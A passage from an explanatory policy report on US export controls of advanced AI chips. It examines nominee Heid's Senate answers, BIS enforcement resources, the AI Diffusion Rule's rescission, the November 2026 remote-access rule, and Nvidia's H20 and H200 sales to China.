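Heid's written answer to the Senate Banking Committee on transshipment, the routing of goods through an intermediate country, was no more specific. Senator Warren asked what he would do about Western technology reaching Russia's military through China, Turkey, Kyrgyzstan and India, and he said he would review licensing policies and "explore ways" to deal with unauthorised re-exports. In a separate reply about AI, he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sought American technology through smuggling and "third-country carve outs", meaning exemptions for particular countries, and that the rules had to address this.

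In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where it saw a risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement applies to front companies regardless of who owns them, but officials still have to recognise false applications.

### The staff and money to catch smugglers

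Senator Warren also asked Heid whether BIS needed more resources, especially technical experts, and whether possible staff cuts worried him. Heid answered that BIS should have adequate resources for its national security mission and that he would work with Congress on this. He did not say whether its current resources were adequate, and he did not address the cuts.

Heid's post would not have included enforcement. The Senate has since confirmed David Peters to lead that work. He has said that enforcement had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. The intermediary in the Super Micro case allegedly spent almost 29 times that amount on servers.

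GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 585 funded positions across BIS in fiscal 2024. It found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last made a bureau-wide one in 2016. More recent staffing is harder to establish. Warren's July letter refers to a loss of about 20% of staff, but that figure is for the entire Commerce Department, and she asked BIS for its own.

The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million that Congress provided for 2026, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The request would pay for 1,077 positions, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports, and would add 290 enforcement agents and 38 engineers who could judge licence questions and testify in criminal cases. The engineers are the kind of experts Warren had asked Heid about.

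BIS says its enforcement has already become far stronger. It reports 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and $108 million in administrative penalties, up from $10 million. The rise in indictments is probably the better sign of wider enforcement, because $95 million of the 2025 penalties came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design tools.

BIS also completed 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods across 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. Checks after shipment can reveal that goods have gone missing, but usually too late to keep them out of China. The Super Micro indictment describes an attempt to make such a check fail.

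Peters also wants higher fines, arguing that current penalties are too low to deter offenders or make companies take compliance seriously. The maximum is now twice the value of an unlawful transaction or about $374,000 per violation, compared with up to $1.2 million per violation under the law on military exports.

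## Did Heid shape the decisions on the AI Diffusion Rule and on Nvidia's sales to China?

No public document or news report shows Heid making any of these decisions or defending them in public, and he never had formal authority over them. He was a congressional aide when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and a nominee from February to September 2025. By the time Trump withdrew the nomination, Heid was on the National Security Council staff. He could have influenced some decisions privately from there, but nobody has reported that he did.

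| Date | Decision | Heid's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | House China committee staff |
| Early April 2025 | White House reportedly drops planned limits on the H20 | Nominee, about to have his hearing |
| Later in April 2025 | Government halts H20 sales to China | Nominee |
| May 2025 | BIS announces it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Nominee |
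| July 2025 | Government agrees to license H20 sales | Nominee, perhaps already on the council's staff |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Council staff at last report, in September 2025 |
| January 2026 | BIS issues a licensing rule for such chips | No newer information |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule | No newer information |

Reporters have named other officials who took part. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Trump had approved new limits three times and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled them. No report has linked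 Heid to the decisions in this way, but that is only weak evidence that he had no part in them, because the press seldom names council staff below the most senior level.

Heid's closest link to these decisions is through the National Security Council, where he worked. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its November 2026 rule and directed its work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Heid would have been an obvious person to work on the rule if he was still at the National Security Council, but the last public evidence of him there dates from 14 months before the rule.

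### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing for advanced AI chips worldwide. It divided countries into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions, while those in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could have expected to be refused a license. Most other countries would have faced limits on how much computing power they could buy. The rule also covered some model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which anyone who wants to copy the model needs.

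Freifeld reported that the House China committee called for worldwide licensing just before the rule came out. Heid was still on the committee's staff and may well have favoured the idea, though aides do not always agree with the members they work for. The committee took its position too late to change much in the rule.

At his hearing in April, Heid needed the support of Republicans who disliked the rule. Senator Ricketts called it "misguided" and complained of "arbitrary purchase limits" and cumbersome licensing in about 150 countries, including allies such as Israel, Export Compliance Daily reported. Ricketts wanted Heid's help developing alternatives. At about the same time, he and Senator Roger Wicker signed a letter asking Lutnick to withdraw the rule before companies had to comply on 15 May, according to Wicker's office (*Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI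 Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

Senator Warren asked Heid in writing whether the United States should use export controls to restrict the spread of AI technology, including its most advanced chips. He told the Senate Banking Committee that the rules had to deal with the Communist Party's use of smuggling and "third-country carve outs", but he neither endorsed nor rejected the AI Diffusion Rule. His answer could equally support worldwide licensing, which leaves smugglers fewer countries to buy from, or a narrower rule for the countries that smugglers use most.

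Warren also asked about a requirement in the rule that certain American companies keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Heid agreed that export controls should help to keep computing infrastructure in the country, but he did not commit to the 50% requirement, saying only that Trump wanted "a robust, domestic compute capacity". Warren then asked for a rigorous review of licence applications from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, weighing the commercial rewards against the risks to American leadership. Heid answered "Yes", but that promise did not require him to refuse any sale.

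News that the administration planned to rescind the rule came on 7 May, the day after the committee approved Heid. Ricketts welcomed the plan in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and said he wanted to help write a new rule. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the existing rule. Industry and foreign partners had been protesting against the rule, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the decision can be explained without Heid's influence. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which caused the confusion over sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

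### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its new interim final rule took effect. An interim final rule applies at once, and the public comments on it afterward. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaces worldwide licensing with two narrower controls, one on remote access and one on exports to five countries.

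The remote access control applies to data centres outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS decides applications case by case.

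If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media show their users.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one networked cluster over several buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. It could run finished models that way, but would struggle to train a large one because training needs many chips working closely together.

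Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and BIS is considering import restrictions and other penalties for governments that tolerate evasion.

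Heid had asked for much of this in 2025. He wanted to keep China from using advanced AI technology remotely and wanted the rules to deal with smuggling through third countries. Senator Banks had named Malaysia and Singapore when he asked Heid about DeepSeek. Heid had also been willing to use tariffs against allies whose companies replaced American suppliers, and import restrictions would put similar pressure on countries that tolerate smuggling.

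But the rule is looser than his answer on remote access. Chinese companies can still rent computing power below the threshold without triggering the new control, and BIS can license larger amounts. Warren had asked about a Chinese company logging into a computer in the United States, but the new control covers data centres abroad. Other people had long been calling for similar measures, so the rule's resemblance to Heid's answers doesn't show that he worked on it.

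A scandal at Nvidia partly explains the rule's timing. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in the week before BIS issued the rule, after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

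The rule is 132 pages long, though, so officials probably did not write all of it in a few days. If Trump had already approved new limits three times, the scandal probably explains the November timing better than it explains the rule's contents. In January, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, expected no significant changes to export controls in 2026 because of Trump's deal with Xi, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026).

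### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The government changed its mind about the H20 three times in 2025. It had prepared limits on sales of the chip to China and could have imposed them in the week of Heid's hearing. On 9 April, the day before he testified, OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025) reported that the White House had dropped the plan. One source said this happened after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centres. The government still halted the sales within days, as Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025) later reported.

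In mid-July, while Heid was waiting for a full Senate vote, Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences to resume H20 sales. The following month the government allowed the sales in return for a 15% share of the revenue, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip because of security concerns.

Trump announced on 8 December that "approved customers" in China could buy the more powerful H200. Heid had ceased to be the nominee three months earlier. CSIS's *Export Controls* describes how BIS considered applications case by case after the January 2026 licensing rule. Reports of licences for Chinese buyers followed in May, and by July more companies had them (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

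Few chips reached China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

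By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, although it still had American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if chips had reached China, Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. He also promised more rigorous procedures for sales of the next generation of chips. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published three days later, Rhodium Group considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement or trading controls for concessions from China.

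### The dispute over selling to China

The administration wanted Nvidia to compete with Huawei in China. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reported that some White House officials thought the H20's failure had helped Huawei. They chose the H200 as a compromise, good enough that Beijing might let companies buy it but weaker than Nvidia's newest chips. California Insider's *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China* reported that White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said Blackwell chips would stay in America and H200s would undergo a security inspection in the United States before going to China.

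Critics thought the H20, though weakened, was still too useful to sell. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that it was about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). Inference also matters for improving models, so a chip that is poor for training can still help a Chinese laboratory advance. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reported that a group of former officials and researchers called the H20 reversal a "strategic misstep".

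Estevez also rejected the commercial argument. He said American companies could find plenty of customers elsewhere, and that selling American technology to China would give it a foundation for its own. CSIS also reports a concern that Nvidia would make H200s for China using factory capacity that could have produced equal or better chips for American customers.

The administration's plan was hard to carry out because any chip good enough to win customers from Huawei would also help China build better AI. Within days of the H200 announcement, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the policy, was no longer sure it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The small number of sales since then supports his doubts and means the policy has so far given China much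 less computing power than critics feared, though largely because of Beijing's restrictions.

### How the decisions compare with Heid's criteria

Heid has not said publicly what he thinks of these decisions. Readers can only compare them with the criteria in his written answers, and he might apply those criteria differently.

Heid had wanted faster updates and a response to smuggling through third countries, but after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS took 18 months to issue a replacement. Dropping the rule did fit his wish for close cooperation with allies, since some of them had objected to it.

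Heid's answers left open in-between cases such as the H20. The chip's speed at inference is a reason to restrict it, but Huawei's chips were closer substitutes for the H20 than for Nvidia's best chips, which is a reason to allow sales. The 15% payment is easier to judge, because his reasons for allowing a sale did not include government revenue.

Heid's criteria count more strongly against selling the H200. Estevez said in January 2026 that China was still "a couple of generations" behind the leading chips and that controls on chipmaking tools were limiting its production. If so, China could not easily have replaced large numbers of H200s with its own chips. The administration hoped to improve American competitiveness, which Heid ranked below national security. But an official who believed the sales would weaken Huawei could argue that they served both aims.

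The H200 decision does not clearly conflict with Heid's promise never to relax chip controls at Xi's request. Trump said he had told Xi about the decision and that Xi "responded positively", which does not mean Xi asked for it. Beijing later restricted H200 purchases, which also makes it less likely that the idea came from Xi.
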